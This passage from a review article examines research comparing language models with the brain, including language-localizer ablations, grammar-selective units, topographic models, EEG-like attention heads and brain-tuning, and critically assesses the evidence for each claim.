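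Othello-GPT meets the first two conditions, because probes can read the board from its internal representation and altering that representation changes the moves it predicts. The taxi model provides a natural example of misrepresentation. When its representation of the wrong intersection becomes most active and it makes a turn that is legal only there, it is reasonable to call this an error about where the taxi is. There is good evidence that Gurnee and Tegmark's map of the world meets the first condition, but much less that it meets the second.

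Philosophers disagree about the third condition. Harding holds that misrepresentation should explain a system's failures, just as representation explains its successes. *Representation in large language models* rejects the condition, arguing that neither representation nor misrepresentation explains anything on its own. According to *Use and usability* (2026), activity can be mistaken only if we assume something about its purpose or about the format that other parts of the system can use. For example, a brain area might respond to both faces and face-like objects. Its response to a face-like object is an error only if the area's job is to detect faces.

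### A transformer modified to resemble the hippocampus

Whittington and colleagues compare a model with a brain, which none of the probes above does. Their model is a transformer that they modified and trained to move around simple spaces. At each step, it receives an observation and a direction of movement and must predict what it will observe next. Suppose it sees a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog and south to a pig. If it then goes west, it should see the cat again. It has never gone west from the pig, so it can predict the cat only if it has learned that the four movements cancel out.

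An ordinary transformer marks each token's position in the sequence. Whittington and colleagues replaced this with a vector e that changes with each movement:

e(t + 1) = σ(e(t) W(action))

Here W is a matrix that the network learns for each direction, and σ is a non-linear function. This update amounts to path integration. The attention step separates places from observations. Its queries and keys use only e, and its values use only past observations. In the example, the movement west brings e back to roughly its starting value, so attention gives most weight to the first step and retrieves "cat".

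After training in many spaces, some units in e were active at regularly spaced locations, like grid cells, and others were active in stripes, like the band cells researchers have reported. The units that set the attention weights resembled place cells. Each was active in only a small part of a space, and that part changed unpredictably from one space to another.

The researchers stress that they relate transformers to the hippocampus on mathematical grounds, not because of this resemblance. They had earlier built a model of the hippocampus, the Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine, which stores combinations of places and observations. They show that a single step of its memory retrieval is almost the same calculation as attention without the softmax. The link is therefore between a modified transformer and a theory of the hippocampus, and its relevance to the brain depends on how accurate that theory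 is.

The result from Whittington and colleagues is weak evidence about ordinary language models. In GPT-2, the position vectors depend only on a token's place in the sequence, and attention mixes position with content. GPT-2 also learns from text, which doesn't force it to represent two-dimensional space as directly as their task does. Whittington and colleagues suggest that grammar might play the role in language that space plays in their task, and that the cortex might do the same computation without the hippocampus, but they test neither idea. *The Giant Hippocampus* extends the analogy to transformers in general, but as a similarity in function, not anatomy.

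The taxi model shows that a transformer can learn to find its way around a city without organising space as the hippocampus does. It has the standard GPT-2 design, and it keeps a running estimate of its position based on its earlier estimates, which is roughly what path integration achieves. Yet the directions that represent intersections inside the model are grouped mainly by which turns are legal and only weakly by distance, and Beckmann and colleagues report no units like grid cells.

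## Language-selective units in models and the brain's language network

The language network lies in a slightly different place in each person, so neuroscientists find it with an experiment called a localizer. The person reads sentences and strings of made-up words in a brain scanner, and the researchers keep the voxels that respond more strongly to the sentences. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2024) applied the same contrast to 18 language models to find out whether they too have a small set of units that specialise in language.

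### Running a localizer on a model

The researchers gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded every unit's activation after each layer. They then compared the size of each unit's activations for the two kinds of text with Welch's t-test:

t = (mean for sentences − mean for non-words) / √(variance for sentences / 240 + variance for non-words / 240)

Suppose a unit's activation averages 0.9 for sentences and 0.6 for non-words, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for both. Its t-value is 8.2. If the standard deviation were 2, the same difference would give a t-value of only 1.6. Units that separate the two kinds of text consistently therefore rank higher.

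Llama-3-8B has 131,072 units, 4,096 in each of its 32 layers. AlKhamissi and colleagues call the top 1% of the ranking (about 1,311 units) the model's language network, and they also tested smaller shares. Taking a fixed share gives every model a "language network", whether or not any of its units are specialised, so the evidence for specialisation has to come from how the selected units behave and how the model performs without them.

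### What the model loses

Before any ablation, all the models shown in the paper complete "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog". Mistral-7B produces "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" when the top 1% of language units are ablated, but completes the sentence normally when an equal number of randomly chosen units are ablated instead.

The researchers measured the damage in ten models with three sets of language tests, SyntaxGym, BLiMP and GLUE. The first two mostly test grammar, for instance by checking whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than an ungrammatical one. Removing 0.125% of the units, about 164 in a model the size of Llama-3-8B, lowered average performance by 0.8 standard deviations (Cohen's d), which researchers usually consider a large effect. Removing the same number of random units lowered it by 0.1 standard deviations.

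Within GLUE, the models lost much of their ability to judge whether a sentence is acceptable or whether its tone is positive, but far less of their ability to judge whether one sentence follows from another. AlKhamissi and colleagues suggest that the inference tasks may depend on other units. The models may also have been closer to guessing on those tasks to begin with, so their scores had less room to fall.

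Random units are a fairly weak control because they match the language units in number but not necessarily in the size of their activations. Some units in a transformer have far larger activations than the rest, and setting one of these to zero could disrupt the model whatever the unit normally does. Control units with activations as large as those of the language units, but no preference for sentences, would test whether activation size explains the disruption.

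The damage also differs from global aphasia, which can leave people able to play chess and do arithmetic. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that a model without its language units can't understand its input, so it fails every task given in words. The ablation shows that the model needs these units for language, but not that it could reason without them. A model that produced nonsense in English but could still continue a computer program or a list of sums would be more like a patient with aphasia.

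### Sentences, word lists and nonsense

Neuroscientists use four kinds of text to separate the language network's response to words from its response to sentence structure. The examples below are invented.

| Kind of text | Example | Real content words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | The farmer fed the hungry goat | yes | yes |
| Word list | goat the fed hungry farmer the | yes | no |
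| Nonsense sentence | The blay pronted the mulky tave | no | yes |
| Non-words | tave mulky pronted drelled blay | no | no |

The human language network responds most to sentences, less to word lists and nonsense sentences, and least to non-words. The models' language units showed a similar pattern on average, and random units did not. The localizer selected units that responded more to sentences than to non-words, so the strongest and weakest responses are unsurprising, even though the researchers used new examples. The responses to word lists and nonsense sentences are more informative, because a unit that only detected real words would respond as strongly to word lists as to sentences.

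The selected units also responded less to arithmetic, C++ code and random characters than to ordinary language, as the human network does. This is good evidence that the localizer finds units that respond to language in particular, and that both words and structure contribute to the response. The result is relevant to both word meaning and composition but can't separate them, because an average over hundreds of units could combine some that respond to words with others that respond to structure.

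AlKhamissi and colleagues also found that small sets of language units predicted activity in the brain's language network better than equally small sets of random units. So the units that distinguish sentences from non-words also carry more of the information that the model shares with the brain.

### Looking for reasoning and theory of mind

The same study tried two more localizers from neuroscience. Researchers find the multiple demand network, which is active in hard reasoning, by comparing responses to difficult and easy problems, in this case arithmetic. They find the theory-of-mind network by comparing responses to ten stories about a person's false belief and ten about an outdated photograph, map or sign.

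If a model had a counterpart of the multiple demand network, removing it should hurt performance most on the hardest problems. AlKhamissi and colleagues tested this with 4,914 multiple-choice mathematics questions at five levels of difficulty and found the pattern in only three of ten models. For theory of mind, they used 620 short stories in which someone moves an object, sometimes while another character is away. In four of the ten models, removing the selected units hurt performance on the false-belief questions more than removing random units did.

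Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested these two localizers more thoroughly in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*. They used 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters, and three benchmarks for each ability. They removed random units and also the units with the lowest activation during the task, which should matter least.

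Removing the top 1% of units did not lower performance significantly more than removing the controls. On the mathematics questions, removing the least active units did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. The localizers also failed to separate arithmetic from theory of mind. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, the units the arithmetic localizer selected mattered more than those the theory-of-mind localizer selected.

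The small number of stories may be part of the problem. With ten of each kind, the top 1% of units would have t-values of about 2.5 or higher by chance, even if no unit distinguished beliefs from photographs. But noise probably doesn't explain everything. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) ran eight localizers for theory of mind and related abilities on 20 models, and found that the selection was reproducible when the researchers left out a tenth of the examples at a time. Different localizers could still select different parts of the same model. So a localizer can find units that reliably respond to a contrast but aren't the ones the model needs for the ability being tested.

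Jamaa and colleagues did not retest the language localizer, which has more examples and produced consistent results in all ten models, but their findings show why a comparison with random units isn't enough. The evidence that models have a counterpart of the language network is fairly good, while the evidence for counterparts of the other two networks is weak.

### Units for particular rules of grammar

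Comparing sentences with non-words is too broad a test to show whether some units specialise in grammar. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, therefore compared grammatical sentences with slightly altered, ungrammatical ones. They made this comparison in seven models, separately for 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, using 1,000 sentence pairs for each phenomenon.

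The top 1% of units for a phenomenon stayed largely the same when the researchers selected them using different halves of the sentence pairs. The overlap ranged from 63% to 95%, compared with 1% by chance. To check that the method didn't simply pick units with unusually large or variable activations, they divided grammatical sentences into two arbitrary groups and ran the localizer on those. The overlap fell to 1.03%.

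Removing the selected units lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.91 points in Gemma to 0.76 in DeepSeek. The gap between selected and random units also shrinks as more units are removed. According to the appendix of *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, removing 5% of the units lowered accuracy by 15.17 points for selected units and 12.72 for random ones.

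The researchers found no all-purpose grammar units. No unit was in the top 1% for all 67 phenomena, and most phenomena shared few units. Agreement was the exception. In English, a verb agrees with its subject ("the dogs are"), a determiner with its noun ("these dogs"), and a word like "themselves" with the word it refers to. These three kinds of agreement shared 15% to 23% of their units with one another, but only 6% to 8% with other phenomena.

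The separation between grammar and meaning was less clear. The researchers replaced nouns or verbs to change a sentence's meaning while keeping it grammatical. The units that responded to these changes overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%, only slightly below the lowest overlap between two kinds of agreement. The agreement units may mainly track agreement, as Kryvosheieva and colleagues argue, but many of them also seem to respond to meaning.

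Agreement units also overlapped across languages, by about 10% between English and Russian and 2% between English and Chinese. Across 57 languages, the overlap for subject-verb agreement was larger between languages with more similar grammar (rank correlation of 0.46). So a multilingual model uses some of the same units for grammar in different languages, but many are specific to one language.

The effects of removing parts of a model can depend on how researchers rank those parts. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) ranked parameters instead of units. Setting the top 1% of shared "core language" parameters to zero made next-word prediction worse by several orders of magnitude, while removing parameters for a single language did more selective damage. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026),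 removing Chinese-selective neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17 models. But only five models showed clear selective damage in both directions, and the results depended on how the researchers measured each neuron's importance.

### Formal and functional competence over training

The uneven success of the localizers fits Mahowald and colleagues' distinction between formal competence (knowledge of the rules of a language) and functional competence (the ability to use language to think and act). Formal competence includes knowing that "blick" could be an English word but "bnick" could not, and that "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine although "a days" is not.

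Given this distinction, it is a mistake to assume that a system that writes well must also think well, or that one that reasons poorly must be a poor model of language. Mahowald and colleagues propose that a model that uses language as people do would need both competences, and might need separate mechanisms for them.

If the language network mainly supports formal competence, a model's match with it should grow while the model learns grammar and then stop growing, even if the model's reasoning keeps improving. In *From Language to Cognition*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) tested this on eight Pythia models of different sizes at 34 stages of training, from random weights to about 300 billion tokens. At each stage, they used 128 language-selective units to predict five sets of brain recordings. They measured formal competence with BLiMP and SyntaxGym, and functional competence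 with six tests of world knowledge, common sense, and physical and social reasoning.

Brain alignment stayed near its starting level for the first 128 million tokens, rose steeply, and peaked at around 8 billion, less than 3% of the way through training. It then levelled off or declined. Formal competence also levelled off early, at around 4 billion tokens, whereas functional competence kept improving. Across training, brain alignment tracked formal competence significantly more closely than it tracked functional competence.

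The researchers' conclusion that formal competence "drives" brain alignment is stronger than the evidence allows. Any ability that develops early and then levels off would track an alignment curve of the same shape, and they did not alter formal or functional competence to see whether alignment changed. Brain alignment also began to rise before scores on the grammar tests did. The researchers suggest that these tests miss gradual progress because each answer counts only as right or wrong. But the functional tests have the same weakness, so they may miss early progress too.

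The finding conflicts less with Kauf and colleagues' evidence for the importance of content words than it first appears to, because a model may learn what common words mean in the same early period as grammar. The curves can't show which kind of learning accounts for the rise in brain alignment.

The study avoids the worst problem with earlier brain scores by testing on whole topics or stories left out of the regression. For the passages that Schrimpf and colleagues used, this method halved the trained models' raw scores. Untrained models still scored about half as high as trained ones. Among the parts of an untrained transformer, attention combined with position vectors gave the highest score. AlKhamissi and colleagues attribute this to the integration of context, though Hadidi and colleagues' results suggest that position and sentence length may be enough to explain it.

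The training curves also support the suspicion that barely trained models produce much of the correlation between next-word prediction and brain alignment. Up to about 2 billion tokens, models that predicted words better also matched the brain better, but this relationship then faded. The relationship between brain alignment and reading behaviour also faded. The researchers used reading times from 180 people to measure how closely a model's difficulty with each word followed the time people spent on it. In the larger models, this measure correlated negatively with brain alignment late in training.

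All five sets of recordings came from the language network or an approximation of it. Later gains in reasoning could still make a model more similar to the multiple demand or theory-of-mind networks, and the researchers recommend testing this.

### Does a single unit mean anything?

Localizers assume that individual units are meaningful parts of a model. But a model could store the same information in mixtures of units. To see the difference, think of each sentence as a point in a space with one axis per unit. Rotating the axes gives every point new coordinates but leaves all the distances between points unchanged:

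X′ = XQ, where QᵀQ = I

RSA based on these distances gives the same result before and after the rotation. Basic ridge regression does too, because its weights can rotate with the activations without becoming larger. So neither method can show whether a model's own units matter.

Rotating the axes of a model's activation space can change how well single units match single voxels. Suppose a voxel's response follows unit 1 perfectly and is unrelated to unit 2, which varies just as much. After a rotation of 45 degrees, each new axis mixes the two units equally, and the voxel's best correlation with a single axis falls from 1 to 0.71.

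de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, made this comparison in 12 models. They used fMRI data from nine people who had read 627 sentences in two experiments, and kept the most reliable voxels in the language network. For each voxel, they found the best-matching unit on some passages and tested the match on other passages.

| | Original units | After random rotation |
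|---|---|---|
| Experiment with 384 sentences | r = 0.065 | r = 0.054 |
| Experiment with 243 sentences | r = 0.071 | r = 0.052 |

Original units matched voxels better than rotated ones in all 12 models, in both experiments. The difference was small, and even the better correlations explained no more than about half a percent of the variance in a voxel's response. The researchers found a similar pattern when they matched units between models (0.27 before rotation and 0.25 after) and to linguistic features, such as whether a sentence is grammatical or how pleasant a word is.

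De Varda and colleagues also searched for the rotation that gave the best match. It did better than the original units in every model, with a large improvement in matching other models and linguistic features and a smaller one in matching the brain. They call the axes "partially canonical" because a unit carries more of the relevant information than a random mixture does, but most of the information doesn't line up with single units. This supports the use of localizers, but a list of the top 1% of units will miss much of what a model does with language.

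Training seems to produce most of the effect. In pairs of Pythia models that started from different random weights, the advantage of the original units was close to zero before training and grew in all five sizes the researchers tested. Mamba shows the same overall pattern as the transformers. The researchers tentatively explain the pattern as a compromise, because concentrating a feature in a few units keeps it separate from others, but a model has more features to represent than it has units.

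### Maps that researchers have to build in

The human language network also has specific locations in the brain. Neighbouring neurons in the cortex tend to respond to similar things, so specialised areas form patches that a scanner can detect. The units in an ordinary transformer have no such arrangement. Shuffling their order within a layer and rearranging the weights to match would not change the output. The language "network" that a localizer finds in a model is therefore a list of units whose positions have no meaning.

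Researchers can produce maps by adding a spatial constraint. In *Topoformer*, Binhuraib, Tuckute and Blauch (2025) placed the units of a BERT model on a grid and restricted parts of its attention calculation to nearby units. After training, units that preferred sentences about living things, for example, lay close together. Separate regions emerged for concrete and abstract meanings, while grammatical contrasts produced only weak patterns. The model scored 75.3 on GLUE, compared with 76.9 for an identical model without the constraint. The main patterns on its map could be aligned with those in the language networks of several people.

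AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, extended the idea to Topo-Omni, a model that takes text, images and sound. They assigned the units of an existing model to positions on a sheet and trained it further on about 4,500 videos with a combined objective:

total loss = task loss + α × spatial loss

The spatial loss is lower when neighbouring units respond alike, and α sets the weight of this loss. The researchers supplied no brain data, yet clusters formed that responded selectively to faces, speech and sentences. Clusters for hard arithmetic and theory of mind also formed, but were less selective than the language cluster. The contrast between conditions was 1.39 standard deviations for language, 0.54 for arithmetic and 0.15 for theory of mind.

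Removing the most face-selective units in the part of the model that processes images left it almost unable to identify faces, but its recognition of bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. This resembles the selective deficits caused by brain damage much more than the collapse after removing language units does. A model can recognise a scene without being able to recognise faces, but a text model needs language to answer any question.

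The map made almost no difference to how well the model predicted brain activity. In 11 of 12 visual areas, its scores did not differ significantly from those of the same model trained without the spatial loss. Its task performance was also about the same. So a model can share information with the brain without sharing its layout, and adding a brain-like layout doesn't necessarily make the information more similar. The sheet also has no hemispheres or folds, and its regions don't have the same relative positions as those in the cortex.

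The spatial loss imitates a constraint that brains have and ordinary transformers lack. Long connections between neurons use space and energy, so keeping similar neurons together reduces wiring. In a transformer, connecting two units takes the same resources wherever they are in the layer, so ordinary training does not favor placing language units next to one another.

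## Whether the brain-like parts of a model do its work

Switching off a model's language-selective units ruins its output, but researchers chose those units for their response to sentences, not for their likeness to the brain. A direct test requires identifying whatever is brain-like in a model, changing it, and checking what the model can no longer do. Two studies from 2026 tried this, and their results seem to disagree. In one, the attention heads that most resembled human EEG mattered much less for solving a puzzle than certain other heads. In the other, models lost linguistic information when they were trained to be bad at predicting brain activity.

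### A puzzle for people and models

In *Large Language Models Show Signs of Alignment with Human Neurocognition*, Pinier, Acuña Vargas and colleagues (2025) gave 25 people an abstract puzzle while recording their EEG and eye movements. Each trial showed a row of seven icons, such as star, star, star, guitar, star, star, star, and asked for the eighth. The answer is "guitar", because the row follows the pattern AAABAAAB, one of eight used in the experiment. Eight open language models received the names of the icons as text.

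People chose correctly 82% of the time. The three models with about 70 billion parameters scored between 75% and 82%, and the five smaller ones scored below 40%. Stronger systems solve the puzzle easily (Gemini 2.5 Pro solved every trial), but researchers can't inspect their activations.

To compare people with models, the researchers averaged the EEG from the front of the head over the moments when a person's eyes settled on an icon, which gave one waveform per pattern. They used RSA to test whether pairs of patterns that were similar in the EEG were also similar in the layer of each model that best separated the patterns. The correlations ranged from 0.17 to 0.25, and none was significant.

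The researchers still saw signs of a real likeness, because all eight correlations were positive, while EEG from around the button press or between trials gave correlations near or below zero. This is weak support because the eight models represented the patterns in very similar ways and the researchers compared them all with the same human data, so eight positive results are only slightly stronger evidence than one.

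### Finding the heads that carry the answer

In *Which Attention Heads Are Like the Human Head?*, Pinier, Opiełka and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same EEG data with 17 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, this time one attention head at a time. Llama 3.1 70B alone has 5,120 heads. To give each head a brain score, they measured how dissimilar its outputs were for each pair of the eight patterns, did the same for the EEG waveforms, and calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of dissimilarities. Each score is based on only 28 pairs, because there are only eight patterns.

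The researchers also scored each head by its contribution to the right answer, using a method from *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023). Todd and colleagues had shown models a few examples of a task, such as pairs of opposites, and found that a small number of heads carry a compact representation of the task, which they call a function vector. Adding the summed outputs of these heads to the model's activations on an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task there. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors had yet to produce this effect in Gemma 3.

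To find function vector heads, researchers compare an intact prompt with a corrupted one. The intact prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then give "clean". The corrupted prompt pairs "house" with "cold" and "eagle" with "small", so it no longer reveals the task. The researchers run the corrupted prompt twice, the second time replacing one head's output with its average output on intact prompts:

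effect of the head = p(right answer with the replacement) − p(right answer without it)

If the replacement raises the probability of "dirty" from 5% to 12%, for example, the head's effect is 0.07. Testing thousands of heads this way takes a lot of computation, so for most models Pinier and colleagues used an approximation:

effect of the head ≈ g · (ā − a)

Here a is the head's output on the corrupted prompt, and ā is its average output on intact prompts. The gradient g is how fast the probability of the right answer changes with each number in the output. In Llama 3.1 70B, the approximation chose 95% of the full method's top 20 heads.

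A third score measures whether a head represents the abstract pattern the same way across English words, German words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. It follows *Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026), which found that the heads that drive a model's answers are largely different from the heads that represent a concept regardless of format. In four models, the two groups shared at most 4 of their top 20 heads.

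In one test of this difference, the researchers gave Llama 3.1 70B prompts that mixed opposites with French translations, so that the model would normally continue in French. For "salty", adding a function vector for opposites made from English examples raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. A function vector made from multiple-choice examples instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, so it evidently encoded the format as well as the task. Vectors from the concept heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 49 points when made from English examples and by 35 points when made from multiple-choice examples.

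### What removing the heads did

Brain scores were almost unrelated to contributions to the right answer, with an average correlation of 0.017 across the 17 models. They were related to the concept score in some models, especially the Llama family, but the relationship was negative in all the instruction-tuned Qwen models.

Pinier and colleagues then set more and more heads to zero, starting with the highest-ranked. Removing many heads harms a model no matter which ones they are, so the researchers subtracted the average loss from removing the same number of randomly chosen heads.

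| Heads removed in order of | Largest average loss beyond random removal | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the right answer | 42.6 percentage points | 12.5% |
| Concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |

The 42.6-point loss is an average over the 17 models and is in addition to the loss from random removal. In Llama 3.1 70B, removing only 125 function vector heads, about 2.4% of its heads, lowered accuracy from 71.5% to below 25%, the accuracy expected from guessing among four options.

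It isn't surprising that these heads came first, since the researchers had selected them for their effect on the right answer to this puzzle. The brain score is more comparable to the concept score, because both rank heads by what they represent. Removing the brain-like heads did less damage than removing the concept heads, but in 15 of the 17 models it did more than removing random ones. The brain-like heads therefore do some of the computation, so the paper's subtitle, "Not the ones that compute", is too strong.

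The brain-like heads may even do more than the experiment could detect. With only 28 pairs and a noisy EEG signal, some of the 5,120 heads will score highly by chance, which makes removing the top-ranked heads look more like removing heads at random. The signal also reflects how people inspect the icons and how hard they find the pattern, not just their reasoning, so a head could resemble what the brain does when it solves the puzzle and still score poorly.

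### Novelty heads and repetition heads

To see what the brain-like heads do, Pinier and colleagues grouped the 20 highest-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 70B by the symbols they attend to. Nine were novelty heads, which attend most to a symbol that appears once, such as the B in AAABAAA. Seven were repetition heads, which attend more to repeated symbols. The other four resembled both groups.

The novelty profile is less distinctive of brain-like heads than this grouping suggests. Across the 17 models, 44.4% of the top 20 brain-like heads had it, compared with 46.7% of all heads. Repetition heads were slightly more common among the top 20 brain-like heads (22.6%) than among all heads (17.5%).

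Novelty heads attend to the symbols that people look at. After the researchers removed general preferences for certain positions, the heads' attention correlated with the time people spent looking at each symbol. The correlation averaged 0.373 and was positive in every model, while for repetition heads it was negative in every model. But in five of the eight patterns, the symbol that appears once is also the right answer. The correlation for novelty heads was much higher in those five (0.47) than in the other three (0.12), so people may have looked at that symbol because it was the answer, not because it appeared only once.

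Even so, the models seemed to rely little on these heads. Removing 800 novelty heads from Llama 3.1 70B lowered accuracy from 71.5% to 63.5%, while removing 800 random heads typically lowered it below 50%. The researchers suggest that the novelty profile could be a by-product of training, since the softmax forces every head to attend to something even when its output has little influence.

A smaller test in the paper's appendix complicates this. The researchers removed 130 repetition heads from the same model, and then 130 novelty heads from the same or nearby layers. Performance fell by 5.5 points without the repetition heads and by 15 without the novelty heads. So the damage depends a good deal on which layers the heads are in, and the random heads in the main experiment did not match the other groups by layer. Removing novelty heads may look harmless partly because many of them are in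 layers where removing any head does little.

The same test measured whether repetition heads build the model's representation of the pattern. Without them, a classifier could still identify the pattern from later concept heads on every trial. The news site ETV Bharat wrote in *AI 'Brain' May Look Like Our Own* (2026) that these heads "help build an abstract sense of the pattern structure", but the test showed no sign of this. The data show only that the two kinds of head tend to occur together.

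### Training a model to predict the brain badly

Merlin and Toneva changed whole models instead of removing parts. They used BERT, GPT-2 (the smallest version) and Llama 3.2 (the 1-billion-parameter version), along with two sets of fMRI recordings of people reading. Eight people read a chapter of *Harry Potter* in one set, and six people read 11 stories from a radio show in the other.

They trained each model further on the text of these stories with two output layers attached. One predicted words as usual, and the other predicted the responses of voxels in language regions:

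total loss = 0.1 × word-prediction loss + 10 × brain loss

The brain loss is the average of −r², where r is the correlation between a voxel's predicted and actual responses. The correlation is squared because predictions that were exactly backwards would still contain all the information. Training the brain output layer to minimise this loss makes it better at predicting the voxels. A gradient reversal layer between the output layer and the rest of the model flips the sign of the adjustments that pass down, so the model's activations change in ways that make the voxels harder to predict. As training goes on, the output layer learns to use whatever information about the voxels remains, and the model loses that information.

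Further training can damage a model for reasons unrelated to the brain. Merlin and Toneva therefore trained a control model in the same way, but shuffled the fMRI images so that they no longer matched the text. They compared a pair of models only if the one trained on unshuffled images predicted brain activity significantly worse than the control and the two did not differ significantly in predicting words. For BERT and *Harry Potter*, the pairs for six of the eight readers met both conditions.

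The tests were more than 200 datasets from a benchmark called Holmes. Given the sentence "And then, the cucumber was hurled into the air", for example, a model has to identify a word's part of speech in one dataset and the semantic role of a phrase in another. A model "wins" a dataset if it does significantly better than the other model.

The controls won significantly more often overall. Their lead was largest in semantics and syntax, but it was not significant for any single area of language when averaged over all models and recordings. The overall difference was significant for BERT and Llama, fell just short of significance for GPT-2 with *Harry Potter* (p = 0.055), and was inconsistent for GPT-2 with the radio stories, where the training had reduced brain alignment less.

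### Brain-likeness or useful information

Merlin and Toneva conclude that brain alignment is necessary for linguistic competence. A simpler explanation also fits their results. Language regions respond to properties of words and sentences, so a model can hardly stop predicting activity in those regions without losing information about the same properties. It will then do worse on tests of those properties, even if nothing about the information is specific to brains.

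The shuffled control can't rule this out. Shuffled images have no consistent relation to the text, so a model can get worse at predicting them without losing any linguistic information. A stricter control would remove the same amount of information about another target that depends on the text, such as the activations of a different language model. If that did as much damage, the brain recordings would be only one of many ways to find useful linguistic information.

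The tests are also probes, so a model could score worse on them without doing anything worse itself. The only task the models performed themselves was word prediction, and the comparison includes only pairs of models that did about equally well at it. The researchers checked this on held-out parts of the same stories, so they could have missed a more general loss. Counting wins shows how often one model beats the other, but not by how much.

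Still, the result is evidence that what models share with language regions includes grammar and meaning. If brain scores depended only on properties such as position and sentence length, making a model worse at predicting the recordings should do little harm to its performance on tests of semantic roles or agreement. Only a few of the Holmes tests measure sentence length and readability.

Jia proposes removing one candidate mechanism from a model's representation and checking whether predictions get worse only for the brain responses that the mechanism should explain. This reverses Merlin and Toneva's procedure and would reveal more about what they removed. For example, if removing information about semantic roles worsened predictions only in regions that track roles, it would be reasonable to conclude that roles account for that part of the match.

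### How far the two results conflict

| | Attention heads | Models trained to predict the brain badly |
|---|---|---|
| Brain signal | Frontal EEG during a puzzle | fMRI of language regions during reading |
| Measure of likeness | RSA on 28 pairs | Predictions for individual voxels |
| Change to the model | Removal of heads, without retraining | Retraining that alters activations |
| Test | Answers to the same puzzle | Probes for linguistic properties |

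Both results can be true because the studies differ in so many ways, as Pinier and colleagues point out. Information about words and grammar could be spread widely through a model, in a form that resembles activity in language regions, while the heads that turn a pattern into an answer don't resemble any activity in frontal EEG.

The results may also differ partly because removing heads and retraining change the model in different ways. If several heads carry the same information, removing one may do no harm because the others remain. Retraining reduces that information wherever it is in the model, so it can reveal a dependence that removing single heads would miss.

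The results also fit AlKhamissi and colleagues' finding that brain alignment develops alongside formal competence more than functional competence. The Holmes tests mostly concern the rules and meanings of a language, while the puzzle is closer to reasoning. But the EEG study didn't measure similarity to the brain's language network, so it can't show that such similarity is irrelevant to reasoning.

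An experiment could separate these explanations by ranking heads by how well they predict activity in the language network while people read, then removing them and testing the model on sentences and puzzles. Until someone does this, the evidence shows only that some of the information models share with language regions is useful for language. Neither study shows that the most brain-like parts of a model account for most of its performance.

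### Tuning models on brain recordings

If a model loses linguistic information when it loses brain alignment, increasing alignment might help it. Merlin and Toneva tested this by leaving out the gradient reversal, so that training made the models better at predicting the recordings. These "brain-tuned" models outperformed the controls in every setting, but the controls had been through adversarial training, so the original models are a fairer comparison. The brain-tuned models outperformed the original models in most settings.

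Models that process sound provide more evidence. They match the brain's language regions mostly because they track low-level features of speech, such as its sounds. In *Improving Semantic Understanding in Speech Language Models via Brain-tuning*, Moussa, Klakow and Toneva (2024) tried to change this in Wav2vec 2.0, HuBERT and part of Whisper. They used fMRI recordings of eight people who had each listened to 6.4 hours of stories, and trained the models to reproduce each response from the preceding 16 seconds of audio.

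To measure how much of a model's match depends on a low-level feature, they subtracted from the activations everything that the feature could predict, then calculated the brain score again:

impact = 100 × (original score − remaining score) / original score

If the score falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the impact is 60%. Brain-tuning lowered the impact of low-level features and raised both the model's match with the brain's language regions on a new story and its performance on several tasks. Tuning on mismatched fMRI data, or on the activations of a larger speech model, did not account for these gains.

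The claim that this improved "semantic understanding" is less well supported. The largest gains were in classifying types of sentence and identifying speech sounds, and identifying speech sounds is an odd test of meaning. Moussa and colleagues treat both tasks as semantic because tuning a speech model on the activations of GPT-2 or Llama 2 also improved them. But that result also shows that a text model can supply at least some of the missing information without brain recordings.

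Later work suggests that brain-tuned models don't just learn the responses of one person. In *Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025), researchers tuned models on several people, and the benefits carried over to new people. *Fine-tuning language encoding models on slow fMRI improves prediction for fast ECoG* (2026) reports that the benefits of tuning on fMRI carried over to ECoG, which would be hard to explain if the models learned only the peculiarities of fMRI.

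Toneva recommends altering language models to learn about the brain, and compares them to the mice and fruit flies that biologists experiment on. A traditional computational model starts from a hypothesis about how the brain works. With a language model, researchers first have to discover its mechanisms before they can alter them and see whether the match with the brain changes. Brain-tuning would produce models that resemble the brain more closely from the start, but it requires a lot of data.

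Her best example is that models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, although they have never processed a sound. Longer written words tend to have more sounds when spoken, so a model that represents the number of letters in a word can predict activity in a brain area that tracks its sounds. When Toneva's group disrupted a model's information about word length, the prediction failed. They recognised the problem only because the auditory cortex is fairly well understood, and Toneva warns that similar coincidences could mislead researchers in areas they know less about, which include those that handle meaning.

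## A workspace for reportable concepts in Claude

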